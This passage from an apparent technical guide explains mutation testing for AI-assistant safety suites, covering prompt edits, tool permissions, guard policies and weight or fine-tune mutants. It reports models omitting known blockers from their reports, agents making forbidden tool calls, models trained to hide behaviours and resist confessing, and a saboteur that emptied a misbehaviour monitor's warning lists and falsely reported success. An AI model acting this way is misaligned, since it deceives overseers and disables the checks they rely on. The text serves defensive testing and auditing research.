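Rehan writes that an intent may fail to activate because it is unrealistic for the prompt or because the prompt's design prevents the failure. The support assistant's design could do this because its specification allows PromptSmith to expand the description of the identity-check tool. In Rehan's example, the expanded description requires the check before any change to an account, and an edit to the system prompt would leave that requirement in place.

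Deleting a safety rule may also leave the test results unchanged because the model's training already makes it follow the rule. Suppose the bank's prompt includes the line "Do not help anyone make a weapon." If the tester removes it, the assistant still refuses to help make weapons, as it refuses the other harmful requests in the suite. The mutant is equivalent to the baseline, even though the deleted line looks like one of the most important in the prompt. Replacing the line with "You may answer questions about making weapons" is more likely to change the assistant's behavior, but a well-trained model may still refuse. To find out whether the suite would detect an assistant that gives such help, the bank may need to run the suite on a model fine-tuned to refuse less often.

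An inactive deletion shows only that the rule is redundant for the current model, and the next model may behave differently. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety findings that OpenAI published with its two new models in November 2026. The new models performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. A deployer who had deleted a line about dangerous requests because it was redundant for the earlier model would have been relying on safety training that was now easier to get around.

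Instructions can also measurably affect whether a model reports obstacles. Under the heading "Blocker Deception", OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes two tests in which the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions that the company added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

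Removing those instructions from Codex would therefore probably create an active mutant. To kill it, a suite would need tasks that the agent can't complete and a judge that checks whether the agent admits the failure in its final report. A suite of solvable tasks would pass with or without the instructions. OpenAI's finding shows the effect of the instructions, but not whether any particular suite would detect their removal. The instructions may have made less difference to GPT-6 Astra, which left obstacles out of its reports less often, and a tester using that model could have wrongly judged them unnecessary.

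The result also depends on the rest of the configuration. In notes to its GPT-6 Astra results, OpenAI warns that Codex's production configuration is more complex than the one it uses to compare different companies' models, and that error rates can differ between the two. An instruction could therefore appear redundant in a simplified test system but matter in the product, or the reverse. The bank should test its deletions on the complete assistant that customers use.

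The bank should also keep its three equivalent mutants, which are inactive under the current model, and probe them again after each model upgrade. If two of them become active under a new model and the suite misses both, the score falls from 67% (18 of 27) to 62% (18 of 29), even though the prompt and the tests are unchanged.

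## Changing policies and tool permissions

The bank's system prompt contains a rule against revealing account details before the identity check. Suppose the account tool also returns no records until the customer passes the check. A program enforces this restriction, so it holds even if a customer persuades the model to ignore the rule. If someone removes the restriction by mistake, the account details are protected only if the model follows the rule, but the assistant seems to work as well as before.

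A tester can seed this kind of defect by removing a restriction, assigning a permission to the wrong tool, or replacing an entire policy with an older or looser one. Security researchers made similar changes to ordinary software long before chatbots existed.

### Mutants of access-control policies

An access-control policy is a set of rules about who may do what with which resource. A program called a policy decision point compares each request with the rules and returns "permit" or "deny". *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) applies mutation analysis to policies written in XACML, a standard language for such rules. There, a test is a request, its output is the decision, and a mutant is a copy of the policy with one element changed.

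One of their examples governs an item called demo:5 in a digital archive. In plain words, its rules are:

```
Rule 1: deny "Dissemination" to testuser1, testuser2 and fedoraAdmin
Rule 2: permit everything else
Use the first rule that applies.
```

The Change Rule Effect operator turns "deny" in Rule 1 into "permit". This changes the answer only for the three named users, so only a dissemination request from one of them can kill the mutant. A tester can also disable the prohibition without editing either rule, by changing the last line to "permit if any rule permits" so that Rule 2 overrides Rule 1.

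Martin and Xie defined eleven operators and produced 906 mutants from 11 policies. Fifty random requests per policy killed 47% of the mutants on average, although they exercised 89% of the rules. Requests from a more sophisticated generator exercised 99% of the rules and killed 59%. The hardest mutants changed how rules or policies combine, and no set of requests killed more than 11% of those. These rates are probably too low, because Martin and Xie included all mutants in the denominator and suspected that many of the hardest ones were equivalent to the original policies.

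Unlike a prompt, a policy in a formal language can be checked by software that compares the original with a mutant and looks for a request on which they produce different decisions. Such a request proves that the mutant is not equivalent and can also be used as a test. Martin and Xie used the tool Margrave for this, but it supported only part of XACML, so its failure to find a difference did not prove that the mutant was equivalent.

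Some tests also need setup before they can reach a rule. *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, by Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon, uses a library system in which one rule bars borrowers from returning books on maintenance days. A test of that rule must first log in a user and lend them a book. Otherwise the return fails because there is nothing to return, and the test passes whether or not the rule exists. The bank's 12 prompts to an empty test system had the same fault.

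The method is still in use. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system in which several language models extract access-control policies from text and a program checks the result. Seeded defects exposed a gap in the checking program that its developers had not noticed before releasing it.

### Ten workflows and 1,084 mutants

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied mutation testing to systems of several language-model agents. Each agent has its own role and tools, and can hand the conversation to another agent. They used ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a programming toolkit. Some came from the SDK's published examples and some from other public projects. Together, the workflows had 49 agents, 47 tools, 65 permissions for an agent to use a tool, 248 explicit restrictions and 41 handoffs.

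In a small customer-service workflow for an airline, a triage agent receives every message and has no tools. It passes general questions to an FAQ agent, which can look up answers, and seat requests to a seat-booking agent, which can change a passenger's seat. Each tool is closed to the other two agents, which makes four restrictions.

Fourteen mutation operators, in four families, each change one element of a workflow's specification.

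| Family | Operators | Mutants run | Example in the airline workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Remove, redirect, reverse or add a handoff | 292 | The triage agent can no longer reach the FAQ agent |
| Permitted tools | Remove a permission, redirect it, make the tool fail, or rename the tool | 345 | The FAQ lookup returns an error |
| Restrictions | Relax, remove or add a restriction | 315 | The FAQ agent gains access to seat changes |
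| Agents and instructions | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or clear one agent's instructions | 132 | The FAQ agent loses its instructions |

The operators produced 1,873 mutants, and a cap on the number per operator and workflow reduced these to 1,084. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times on the original and three times on the mutant, and took a majority vote. The experiment took 29,601 runs.

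They scored the suites by three separate criteria for a kill:

- Under the structural criterion, a test kills a mutant if the set of tools used, blocked calls or handoffs differs from the original's.
- The outcome criterion looks at the order of the steps and at whether the agent completes the task or reports that it can't.
- The safety criterion requires a successful call to a tool that the original specification forbids that agent to use.

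The criteria can give different results for the same mutant. If the FAQ lookup returns errors, the agent may still call it and make the same handoffs, leaving the structural record unchanged. But the passenger gets no answer, so the outcome criterion registers a kill. The safety criterion does not, because no agent has done anything forbidden.

All four test suites drew on one list of 403 items: every agent to reach, every permitted tool to use, every handoff to trigger and every restriction to challenge. A language model wrote one user message for each item. The developer-style suite covered agents within two handoffs of the entry point, along with their permitted tools. The task-success suite reached each agent once and used one tool for each agent that had any. The random suite sampled 10% of the list, and the full suite covered all of it.

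| Suite | Structural criterion | Outcome criterion | Safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Task-success | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random 10% | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Full | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even the best of the three ordinary suites missed 44% of the mutants in which an agent could make a forbidden call.

### Why a lifted restriction goes unnoticed

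Suppose the tester relaxes the restriction on the airline's FAQ agent so that it can change seats. A passenger who asks about baggage still gets an answer from the FAQ lookup. A passenger who wants a window seat still goes through triage to the seat-booking agent, which makes the change. The defect shows only when the FAQ agent is asked to change a seat. The original agent reports that it may not use the tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh found that the mutant sometimes, but not always, makes the change.

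Faults that restrict an agent are much easier to catch than faults that loosen its restrictions. By the outcome criterion, the developer-style suite killed 97% of the mutants with an added restriction, because an agent had lost a tool it needed and an ordinary request failed. It killed only 62% of the mutants with a relaxed restriction and 28% of those with a removed restriction. The other two ordinary suites caught 19% and 20% of the removed restrictions. Customers will also complain if an assistant can no longer change seats, but hardly anyone will report that the wrong agent can now change them.

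Missing restrictions are harder to detect when the model behaves better. The ordinary suites scored above zero on the safety criterion partly because agents sometimes made a forbidden call that the test had not asked for. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that these suites would score zero with an ideal model, which never makes such a call unless asked. The restriction would still be missing, but the tests would not reveal this before a customer or an attacker asked for the forbidden action.

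### How much weight the scores can bear

The full suite scores 100% by construction, because a mutant was counted only if at least one relevant test from the full list killed it. Under the outcome criterion, for example, this rule excluded 26 of the 126 removed restrictions, some of which may be real defects that no prompt on the list could expose. The full suite is therefore a reference point for the other suites, and its score doesn't show that it would catch every fault.

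The full suite is also much larger, with 403 tests compared with about 40 in the random suite and at most 98 in the task-success suite. A tenth of the tests killed nearly half the mutants, so some of the gap may come from the number of tests rather than the choice of tests. A fairer comparison would include 403 ordinary requests. But the extra tests would probably help little with restrictions, because another hundred questions about baggage would give the FAQ agent no reason to change a seat.

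The ordinary suites are simple imitations of how developers test, built by rule from the same list. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that the tests shipped with real agent projects were weak at detecting mutants in the code that connects a language model to the rest of the system. This supports the general picture, although those mutants were faults in code, not changes of permission.

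The scoring favored the ordinary suites in one respect, because the structural and outcome criteria count a change in the recorded steps as a kill even if the final reply is as good as before. A suite that judges only the reply would miss some of those mutants.

OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, both wrote the test messages and ran all the agents. A newer model might attempt forbidden calls less often or write better tests. A smaller pilot run produced the same ranking of suites, but the percentages could change a good deal with a different model.

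The 19–28% figure for removed restrictions is the easiest to misread. In this test system, an agent can use a tool only if that agent-tool pair is on a list of permissions, and a separate list of restrictions blocks particular pairs. "Relaxed" moves the FAQ agent's access to seat changes from the restrictions to the permissions, so the agent can then change seats. "Removed" only deletes the restriction, which leaves the pair on neither list, so the agent still can't use the tool.

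Therefore, none of the removed restrictions could lead to a forbidden call, and the tests that killed those mutants detected other changes in the agents' recorded behaviour. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute the low score to agents seldom using a capability they have newly gained, but that explanation fits the relaxed restrictions better. Those mutants do give an agent a forbidden tool, and the ordinary suites caught 49–62% of them by the outcome criterion. The safety scores of 40–56% are also relevant, though they include permissions redirected to a forbidden tool.

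In a different system, removing a restriction could be just as dangerous as relaxing it. The policies that Pretschner and colleagues studied have a default decision for requests that no rule covers. If the default is to permit, deleting a prohibition allows access to the resource it protected. Before choosing operators, the tester should find out what the bank's tools do when no rule applies.

### A test for every prohibition

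Every prohibition needs at least one test that tries to break it. If the account tool must not return records before the identity check, some test has to ask for records before the check. The team can often adapt existing tests, and *Transforming and selecting functional test cases for security policy testing* automates this using mutated policies. For example, the tester can remove the identity check from the bank's test in which a verified customer asks for a balance, and then expect a refusal.

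Writing the request is not enough, because the agent may never attempt the forbidden call. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, a May 2026 study of the same ten workflows, Kahani and Bagherzadeh argue that a missing tool call does not show that a test exercised the restriction. They ask for explicit evidence, such as a blocked attempt in the log. They had a language model write messages that tempted agents to use forbidden tools, with up to five attempts for each of the 248 restrictions, and drew 23 forbidden calls. In the airline workflow, the messages drew none for the four targeted restrictions. Requests about seats went to the agent that was allowed to handle them.

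Messages of this kind did much better in the mutation study, where the full suite produced forbidden calls in 116 of the 126 mutants with a relaxed restriction. The agents were probably more likely to use a tool that the specification now listed as available to them. When a message draws no forbidden call from the original agent, the restriction may be working or the message may be too weak. Running the same message on the relaxed mutant helps to tell which. If it draws no forbidden call there either, the test is not checking the restriction and needs rewriting.

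The bank can also test the restriction without the model, using a short script that requests account records directly from the tool, with no identity check on file, and confirms that the tool refuses. This applies Martin and Xie's method to an assistant's tools. The script would catch the lifted restriction every time, however cautious the model is. The bank still needs to test the assistant in conversation, because the script can't show whether a customer could persuade it to make that request.

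Scripts also save time, since prohibitions usually outnumber permissions. The largest of the ten workflows has 12 agents and 12 tools, and 132 of the 144 possible agent-tool pairs are restricted. In the May study, testing this workflow's permissions, restrictions and handoffs by conversation took more than five hours. The bank could check every prohibition by script and use conversations only for those whose failure would do real harm, such as the prohibitions on moving money or disclosing records.

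A script should check more than the answer. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) seeded faults in a system that checks agents' tool calls before they run. Some of the faults dropped an argument from the call, and in nearly half of those cases the decision to allow or deny stayed the same, so only comparing the recorded requests exposed the fault. At the bank, a request for one customer's records might lose the account number on its way to the permission check, which could then correctly refuse the request but for the wrong reason.

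Shaw's system also has a setting that controls what happens when the permission check returns no usable decision. By default, the call proceeds and the system raises an alert. Changing such a setting from "refuse" to "proceed" creates a realistic mutant, which a suite can kill only if one of its tests makes the check unavailable.

A tester can also restore an entire old policy, such as last year's permissions file, and run the suite. This simulates mistakes like the update that brought back Grok's retired instructions. As with a truncated prompt, a kill shows only that the suite detects at least one of the changes, so it also helps to seed each difference separately, starting with those that give the assistant more access.

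### Content policies that a model reads

Some policies are written in ordinary language for a model to apply. For example, a deployer may give a guard model, which screens messages or images, a written policy on what to block. The tester can mutate this policy the same way as a system prompt, but looks for a change in what the guard lets through.

A small edit to a policy can reverse the correct decision. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small model to follow whatever policy it receives, using examples in which the same content breaks one policy and complies with another. For example, removing a group from a hate-speech policy's protected classes makes an attack on that group permissible. To detect that edit, a test suite needs an attack on that group, because attacks on the groups that remain protected would get the same decision under both versions.

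The same reasoning applies when a looser policy replaces the whole text. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) judges 62 pairs of images under five policies. The most permissive treats all human expression as safe, while under the strictest even innocuous physical contact may count as unsafe. An image that both a strict and a permissive policy allow could not reveal a swap from one to the other. If the bank's policy blocks requests for another person's account details and the looser version exempts relatives, the suite needs a message from someone who claims to be the customer's daughter.

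Many guard models' decisions depend little on the policy they are given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same images under policies that required opposite decisions. It reported two scores, each from 0 to 100. The F1 score combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The policy-shift score gives credit only if the model handles the change of policy correctly.

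| Model | F1 score | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which they trained for the task | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The first three models have similar F1 scores, but GPT-5.4 is far better at following a change of policy. *SingGuard* (2026) attributes failures to follow such changes to training on fixed labels, which teaches a guard to associate certain content with "unsafe" whatever the current rules are.

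With a guard like that, many mutants of the policy may be equivalent to the baseline, and the score will leave them out. But a guard that ignores a loosened policy will probably also ignore a tightened one, so when the bank adds a rule against a new kind of fraud, the guard may keep letting those messages through.

The tester must also decide which policy determines the right answers. *SingGuard* recomputes the correct label every time the policy changes, which suits training, where the model should learn to follow the current text. But in mutation analysis, the expected answers must stay based on the deployer's intended policy. If the bank's suite generates its expected answers from the live policy file, a mutant that exempts relatives will change both the guard's decision and the expected answer, and the test will pass. Pretschner and colleagues give a similar warning about generating both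 the tests and the program that enforces a policy from the same file. The bank should store its expected answers separately and have a person approve any change to them.

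## Altering the model's weights: from DeepMutation to weakened fine-tunes

To find out whether a suite would catch a bad model update, such as OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a tester needs a model with a known defect in its weights. Researchers have made such models since 2018, at first from small image classifiers.

### Faults in training and faults in the finished network

Programmers write the code that trains a neural network, but training produces the weights that determine the network's answers. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines eight mutation operators for defects in the training data and the training code. Five damage the data by duplicating, mislabelling, removing or shuffling examples, or by adding noise to them. The other three change the code by removing a layer of the network, adding one, or removing activation functions, which let a network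 learn more than weighted sums. After each change, the tester trains a new network, the mutant, from scratch.

Training is slow, so Ma and colleagues added eight operators that alter a finished network directly. One of them, Gaussian fuzzing, adds mostly small random amounts to selected weights. Others shuffle a neuron's weights, block a neuron's output, swap two neurons or switch off a whole layer. A tester can make hundreds of these mutants without further training.

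The tester then runs every mutant on the test images that the original network classifies correctly. Ma and colleagues discarded any mutant that misclassified more than 20% of them, because it behaved too differently from the original.

The ordinary mutation score is of little use here. With thousands of test images, at least one is likely to get a different answer from almost any mutant, so nearly every mutant dies. Ma and colleagues count classes instead. A test image kills a class of a mutant if the original correctly puts the image in that class and the mutant doesn't. The score is:

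score = (classes killed, added up over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

Suppose a network reads handwritten digits, with ten classes, and the tester has two mutants. In the tests, one mutant misreads some images of 3, 5 and 8, and the other misreads only some images of 8. The score is (3 + 1) / (2 × 10), or 20%. The ordinary score would be 100%, because the tests killed both mutants. But the 20% may understate how thorough the tests are. If the mutants read every image of the other digits correctly, no test image could have killed those classes.

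Ma and colleagues tried this on two networks that read digits (MNIST) and one that classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10). To check that the score reflects the quality of the tests, they compared samples drawn evenly from all ten classes with skewed samples, in which about 80% of the images came from one class. The even samples scored higher every time. This is partly because of how the score is defined, since it counts classes and a skewed sample has few images of nine of them. But the mutants' average error rate, which doesn't count classes, was also higher for the even samples. The table gives this error rate for samples of 1,000 test images.

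| Network | Faults in training: even sample | Faults in training: skewed sample | Faults in the finished network: even sample | Faults in the finished network: skewed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, smaller network | 0.23% | 0.17% | 4.38% | 4.06% |
| Digits, larger network | 0.66% | 0.21% | 1.55% | 1.47% |
| Photographs | 17.20% | 13.44% | 11.48% | 9.00% |

Many of the differences are small. More tests also aren't always better. For the photograph network, mutants with faults in training averaged only 3.84% errors on 5,000 images that the network had seen in training, against 17.20% on 1,000 images it had not seen. A safety suite could be similarly weak if its prompts have leaked into the model's training data.

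The scores also show where a test set is weak. For the smaller digit network, images of 3 scored lowest, with 6.25 of a possible 10 percentage points, and images of 8 scored highest, with 9.72. A tester would therefore add more difficult images of 3.

The class-based score would be misleading for a safety suite that used categories of harm in place of digits, because a safety defect may affect only one category, while a digit mutant can go wrong on any digit. If the bank's suite has ten categories and the seeded defect is a tendency to endorse risky investments, even a perfect suite might kill only one class in ten. The ordinary score suits such mutants better, provided the tester decides beforehand which difference counts as a kill.

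### Operators taken from real faults

Ma and colleagues wrote that they did not intend their operators to simulate human mistakes, but later researchers tried to imitate those mistakes more closely. MuNN, another system from 2018, had five operators that all alter a finished network. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) report in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that its developers showed that networks of different depths need different operators, and that testers should design operators for each domain instead of using one common set.

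In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) based their mutation operators on real faults in deep-learning programs. They took the faults from three earlier studies, which drew on questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, bug reports on GitHub and interviews. They left out faults that always crash the program, since any test would catch those. From the rest they derived 35 operators and implemented 24 in a tool that changes the data or the code before training. Some operators resemble DeepMutation's, such as wrong labels and missing data. Others imitate a developer's poor choices, such as too low a learning rate, an unsuitable loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), or no validation data.

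Training involves chance, so two networks trained the same way can differ. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and each mutant 20 times by default and statistically compares each mutant's runs with the original's.

Eight of the 24 operators also have an adjustable strength. For example, "Remove training data" can remove anywhere from 1% to 99% of the data. The tool looks for a setting that the tests can detect but not too easily. It tries the strongest setting first, then uses binary search to narrow down the weakest detectable fault. The operator's score is the range of strengths detected using the test set, divided by the range detected using the training data. In Humbatova and colleagues' example, the fault is detectable with the training data once more than 5% of the examples are missing, but with the test set only at 25%. With 99% as the maximum, the score is (0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99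 − 0.05), or 0.79.

Using the training data as the standard for judging test sets is debatable. Humbatova and colleagues chose it because a network should be most sensitive to the examples it learned from, but the mutants of DeepMutation's photograph network made far more errors on unseen images than on training images. A test set more sensitive than the training data would get no credit for the extra sensitivity.

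Grading a fault by strength is still useful for language models. The bank could train several versions of one defective assistant, with more or fewer bad training examples, and find the mildest version that its suite catches. It would then measure the defect's strength with an activation probe instead of the training data, because the probe shows how mild the defect can be before it stops affecting behaviour.

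Humbatova and colleagues compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, an extension of DeepMutation that alters networks after training. They weakened the test sets for classifiers by keeping only the inputs on which the network was completely confident, and measured how far each tool's score fell. DeepCrime separated weak test sets from strong ones significantly better than DeepMutation++ did.

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) then compared both kinds of mutant with 86 real faults. Tests that exposed a mutant were more likely to expose the matching real fault if the mutation was made before training. This advantage held across individual operators, so it wasn't due to a few good ones.

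Even these mutants are simpler than many real faults. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that DeepCrime makes one change at a time, while the real faults researchers have collected can involve several. OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o failure on a combination of changes, an extreme case of such a fault.

### Choosing fewer and better mutants

Realism is expensive. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, cite an analysis with DeepCrime that took more than 123 hours for one small digit-reading network. They looked for settings of DeepCrime's operators that produce mutants with two good qualities. A mutant is resistant if few tests expose it and those tests expose few other mutants. It is realistic if the tests that expose it also expose a real fault in the same system, and about as often. They compute realism as:

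realism = Σ min(p, q) / Σ max(p, q)

Here p is the share of a mutant's retrained copies that a given test exposes, q is the same share for the real fault, and the sums run over all tests. Suppose there are two tests. The first exposes the mutant in 80% of copies and the real fault in 40%, and the second exposes the mutant in 20% and the real fault in 60%. The realism is (0.4 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.43. A value of 1 would mean that each test exposes the mutant and the real fault in the same share of copies.

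For most operators, the median realism was only about 0.15 to 0.30, although some mutants came close to 1. Resistance and realism were largely unrelated, so a hard-to-kill mutant on a list of survivors may not resemble anything that goes wrong in practice.

Ahmed and Makedonski chose settings using three collections of faults and tested them on a fourth. This cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, which saved a great deal of computing. Typical resistance and realism hardly changed, and the share of mutants above the median on both rose only slightly, from 22.1% to 26.6%.

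A deployer would struggle to repeat this exercise, because the realism formula needs a real fault and a corrected version of the same system. The bank may have one such pair or none. The computation required is an even bigger obstacle. The smaller digit network in *DeepMutation* has 107,786 adjustable numbers, and a language model with 70 billion has about 650,000 times as many. Nobody will train a model of that size from scratch 20 times for each mutant. Researchers are working on faster methods for small networks. Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, reuse computations that a mutant shares with the original, which speeds up the testing without changing the score.

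### Why random noise makes a poor safety defect

Adding noise to a language model's trained weights is a poor imitation of a safety defect, though it is easy to do and requires no further training.

When GPT-4o became sycophantic, it still wrote fluent answers but had developed a specific tendency to please. Random noise in the weights doesn't target a particular behavior in this way. A little noise will probably leave the replies much as they were, while a lot will damage grammar, facts and safety together. Almost any suite would detect a model that writes nonsense, so killing that mutant is no evidence that the suite would detect flattery. An intermediate amount of noise may happen to weaken one safety rule and nothing else, but the tester would have to make and examine many mutants to find such a case.

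Even then, the tester wouldn't know in advance what the defect was. Deleting the identity rule has an expected consequence, so the tester can write an activation probe for it. A mutant made with noise has no such consequence to probe for, so if it survives, the tester can't tell whether the suite has a gap or the noise did nothing that matters.

Noise also doesn't correspond to a mistake people make. Humbatova and colleagues object that DeepMutation++'s changes to finished networks are unlikely to happen in practice. The nearest equivalent in a language model is compression, in which a deployer rounds the weights to save memory. Compression does cause small errors throughout a model, but a tester worried about them can run the suite on the compressed model.

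The difficulty comes from the assumptions behind mutation analysis, which *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) argues don't carry over simply to machine learning. One of these, the competent programmer hypothesis, needs a clear idea of what counts as a small mistake. A programmer can see what a small change to a program does but not what a small change to a billion weights does, so a defect in a language model is better defined by the behaviour it produces.

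### Training a defect in

To make a weakened fine-tune, the tester gives a finished model a short period of further training that teaches the chosen defect. The research literature calls such models model organisms. The training material can take several forms:

- **Examples of the bad behaviour.** The model learns from conversations in which an assistant already has the defect. For the bank, these could be chats in which the assistant praises a customer's plan to put all their savings into one company.
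- **Outputs produced under a hidden instruction.** The tester tells a model to misbehave, collects its replies, deletes the instruction and trains on what is left. The new model learns to act as if the instruction were still there.
- **Documents describing the behaviour.** The model reads invented reports or articles about an assistant that behaves badly, and comes to behave like the assistant in the documents.

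The first two often overlap, because the easiest way to get thousands of bad conversations is to instruct another model to produce them. These methods yield a mutant that needs no suspicious text in its prompt, so the bank can keep its system prompt, tools and policies unchanged and replace only the model.

The documents usually describe an assistant with a particular name, and the model may adopt the behaviour only when its system prompt gives it that name. If the documents are about "PRISM-4" and the bank's prompt calls the assistant something else, the defect may not appear, and the mutant may look equivalent to the baseline.

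Unlike a mutated prompt, which is only text, a weakened fine-tune is also a working model with a safety problem. The bank should keep the model on a separate system with no real customer data, restrict who can use it, and delete it when nobody needs it any more.

### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

Training method affects how hard a defect is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 hidden behaviours. Some appear in many conversations, such as flattering the user or becoming increasingly excitable. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another leans towards Russia's interests when discussing policy.

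Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats so that the model would otherwise behave normally. The other used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted their behaviour when asked. A model that was concealing something might not, so Sheshadri and colleagues added two kinds of further training against confession. The milder kind trained the models on replies from which a model had removed any confession. The stronger kind also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and the two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

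An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged at least one guess correct. In the simplest of 13 tool configurations, the agent could only chat with the model and add to its system prompt. Each of the other 12 added one tool, which either fed the model unusual input, such as raw text to continue, or examined its internal activity. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each configuration.

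With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, has a helper model write many text fragments, lets the model under examination continue them, and returns all the results to the agent. Tools that examine internal activity did less well than the best tools of this kind.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across all configurations, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who had practised only on the easier models would have been badly overconfident about the harder ones.

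Much of that gap depends on how the agent searched. A model trained on documents tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text, and the best tool exploits this, with a success rate of 86.6% on the easiest group. When the agent could only chat, success rates for the two training methods were much closer. Among models with the milder training against confession, the agent succeeded in 40.2% of runs on those trained on documents and about 34% on those trained on conversations. The bank's suite sends ordinary messages and scores the replies, so the smaller gap is probably a better estimate of how much the choice of training method would affect its score.

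These models may also be easier to detect than ones that go wrong by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, while a problem that emerges gradually may be more spread out. A small, readable change should help tools that look inside a model more than it helps a suite of prompts. All the main results come from one base model, and other models might respond differently.

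### Anthropic's saboteurs

Sheshadri and colleagues' agent could assume that every model had a hidden behavior, but in a real audit, the auditor has to decide whether anything is wrong at all. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how well an auditor makes that decision, using a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model.

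They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work, and trained three copies of it to sabotage that work. The training data came from a model acting under a hidden instruction, and they then removed the instruction. They did not train the copies to conceal their sabotage. When one copy had to fix a crashing program that monitors AI systems for misbehaviour, it emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was working again.

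An automated agent then tested all five models, using about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A second model scored and summarised the transcripts. A human researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to read the results and classify the models without knowing which were which.

| Model | Additional training | Automated audit alone | Human with the automated audit |
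|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Sonnet 4.5 | None | Not flagged | Benign |
| Constitution model | Documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave | Not flagged | Benign |
| Question-and-answer saboteur | Coding sessions and answers produced under an instruction to sabotage subtly | Missed | Saboteur |
| Document saboteur | Coding sessions produced under the same instruction, and documents describing the sabotage | Missed | Saboteur |
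| Egregious saboteur | Coding sessions produced under an instruction to do as much damage as possible | Caught | Saboteur |

The researcher put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Five correct answers are a small sample, and coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32. But the researcher also found transcripts of all three saboteurs openly sabotaging, which are stronger evidence than the number of correct answers.

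### How averages hid the evidence

The automated audit had collected enough evidence to catch the two saboteurs it missed. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the audit lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and combined the summaries into an overall report.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge scores each of 2,100 transcripts from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. A saboteur scores 10 on ten transcripts, all of which show clear sabotage, and 2 on the rest, for an average of 2.04. A benign but erratic model scores 4 on 200 transcripts and 2 on the rest, for an average of 2.19, so it looks worse than the saboteur.

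Something like this seems to have happened in Anthropic's test. All five models, including the benign ones, showed more diffuse bad behaviour than the Sonnet 4.5 that customers use, and this behaviour probably obscured the few clear cases. The researcher found those cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The category "unprompted bizarre behavior" was especially helpful, although it is not directly related to sabotage.

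Counting the transcripts above some threshold would preserve more of the evidence than averaging does, but someone would still have to read them. One of the benign models, working as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report, which would have been counted the same way as sabotage. The researcher looked for more examples and could not substantiate any.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the automated audit would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the Sonnet 4.5 that customers use. But the two benign models also scored significantly worse than that version, so in a mutation analysis with that baseline, a suite could appear to kill a fine-tune that has no seeded defect. Since any fine-tuning can have side effects, the bank should train a control in the same way as the mutant, but on harmless conversations, and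 use it to check that a kill was caused by the seeded defect rather than the extra training.

### What carries over to a fixed suite

In both experiments, the auditing agent could ask another question if a reply looked odd. A fixed suite sends the same prompts whatever the model answers, so the experiments' success rates are not mutation scores. The 35.5% in AuditBench doesn't mean that a fixed suite would kill about a third of those models.

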